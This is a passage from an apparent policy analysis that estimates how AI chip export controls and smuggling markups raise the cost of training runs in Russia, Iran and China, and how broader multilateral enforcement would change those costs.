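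Buyers who go through Shenzhen compete with Chinese companies. Shalev puts the price of an eight-chip server there at $3 million to $3.4 million in November. If the Chinese markup were 5.5 and a Russian customer paid 50% more than a Chinese one, the total markup would be about 8 and the multiplier about 6. A buyer with a good contact in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might avoid the Chinese market and pay only two or three times the American price, for a multiplier of 1.7 to 2.4.

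The multiplier could be higher in Russia and Iran than in China. Neither country has a domestic AI chip comparable to the 910C, so smugglers have no local alternative to compete with on price. Russia and Iran could try to import Ascend chips, but Huawei can't supply all its Chinese customers and would have little reason to offer a discount. If Russian buyers paid twice the Chinese price for 910C servers, the multiplier on those chips would rise from 3.9 to 6.0. For comparison, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that China's premium on machine tools settled near 300% once Russia had lost its Western suppliers.

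Russia and Iran also have no company like ByteDance or Tencent, which can order 100,000 chips at a time and press sellers for better terms. They have far fewer resellers than China, so sellers face less competition.

The size of the order would be a problem even for a government. The 1,020 B300 servers for the run would cost about $3.1 billion at the Shenzhen price of $3 million each. Russia's total imports of integrated circuits came to between $200 million and $300 million a month in 2023, according to customs data that Kossek and Stewart examined. One cluster would cost as much as 10 to 15 months of those imports. But a small country may want only one cluster. Smugglers might be able to supply the 8,200 chips for it over a year or two without changing the world market, though they couldn't do the same for a dozen Chinese companies.

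### If more supplier countries enforced the same limits

Far more countries backed the sanctions on Russia than the US chip controls on China, yet studies disagree about whether Russia's imports fell. Risinger and Hilgenstock, who mostly used figures reported by exporting countries, found that imports of war-critical goods were down by more than half for a long period. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that suppliers in other countries fully replaced the lost imports for 73% of strategic products. For chips, Kossek and Stewart found a sharp fall in exporters' data but a rise in Russian customs data. The studies agree much more closely that prices rose.

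Russia could replace so much mainly because China makes most of these goods and didn't join the sanctions. No country could supply China with AI chips in the same way. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the advanced memory. If every country with chipmakers, data centers or resellers enforced the same limits, smugglers would have few places left to buy.

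Some of this has begun under American pressure. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Stan. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) tests a similar approach in a three-country trade model and finds that secondary sanctions, which punish companies elsewhere for supplying the target, are effective at reducing Russia's imports of critical technology. Because the result comes from a simulation of trade in general, it is weak evidence of how much the price of one product would rise.

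The largest gap has been in chipmaking equipment. Goujon and colleagues explain that, as of February 2025, Japan and the Netherlands still allowed their companies to service machines already installed in Chinese factories, while American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers. The American companies argued that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work. Delays in Washington also helped Huawei, which had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory because news of the planned limits came out six months before they took effect.

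Stricter enforcement against smuggling would, by itself, raise the multiplier to no more than about 3.9, because developers would then switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. Limits on servicing and memory would make those chips scarcer and more expensive. If the price of a 910C server doubled, the run would cost about 6 times as much on Huawei's chips as it would without export controls, and it would be worth paying smugglers up to 8 times the American price for a B300.
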